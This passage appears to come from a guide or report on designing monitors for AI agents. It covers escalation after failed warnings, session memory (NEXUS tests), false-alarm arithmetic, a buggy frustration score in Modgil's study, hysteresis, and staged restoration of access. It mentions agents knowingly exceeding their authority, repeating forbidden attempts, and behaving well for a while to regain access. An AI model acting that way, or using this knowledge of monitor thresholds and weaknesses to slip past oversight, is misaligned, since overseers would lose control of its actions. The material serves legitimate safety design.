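A failed message is evidence about what caused the harmful behaviour. Suppose that 80% of harmful flags come from honest mistakes, which a message corrects 80% of the time, and 20% come from a model knowingly exceeding its authority, which a message never corrects. The first message then stops 64% of the harmful behaviour. Most of what remains is deliberate, so a second message stops only 36% of the remainder, and a third stops only 11% of what is left after that. As *e* falls, the monitor has reason to use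 more force each time, even if the possible damage has not changed.

A monitor needs a memory of earlier turns to do this. When Hossain and colleagues tested NEXUS on sessions that became dangerous over several turns, it missed all 95 critical turns when it judged each turn separately. It caught all 95, with no false alarms in 25 legitimate sessions, once they gave it a running record of the sensitive items the agent had seen, the permissions it had gathered, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total spending. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves, and no false alarms in 25 sessions is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

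The monitor should not simply add up flags over a whole session. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, a rule that escalates after three flags would affect about 5% of harmless sessions with 200 actions but 76% of those with 1,000. Requiring the three flags to fall within 50 consecutive actions would reduce the share of longer sessions affected to at most about 7%.

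The monitor should keep a record of repeated attempts at the same forbidden result for the whole session, but two unrelated false alarms an hour apart mean very little.

### Stepping back down

A monitor that can only escalate will eventually treat every long session as an emergency. One of the monitors in Modgil's study did this by accident. It scored the agent's apparent frustration and recommended an intervention whenever the score was high. Across five runs, the score rose to its maximum and the monitor raised alarms on 39% to 83% of all actions. Modgil first concluded that the agents failed to recover from difficulty. He later published a correction, because the code that should have lowered the score over time had never run, and none of the monitor's eight rules could lower it.

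The monitor therefore needs a way to lower the score, using evidence from outside the agent, such as a passing test, a reverted file or a reviewer's decision. An apology from the agent should not count. When a reviewer finds that a flag was false, the monitor should return the session to normal at once and make an exception for only the flagged action.

Modgil also suggests, but did not test, hysteresis (using a lower threshold for relaxing than for escalating) and a cool-down period after each intervention. For example, a monitor might pause a session when the estimated chance of harm reaches 12% and resume normal work only when it falls below 5%, so that small changes around one threshold don't repeatedly stop and start the agent. A cool-down should apply to messages but not to blocks, since a dangerous action is still dangerous when it comes soon after another.

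The monitor should restore access in stages, starting with actions that are easiest to undo. If the monitor detects signs that the agent knowingly broke a rule, a person should decide whether to restore access, because an agent can easily behave well for a while and this proves little.
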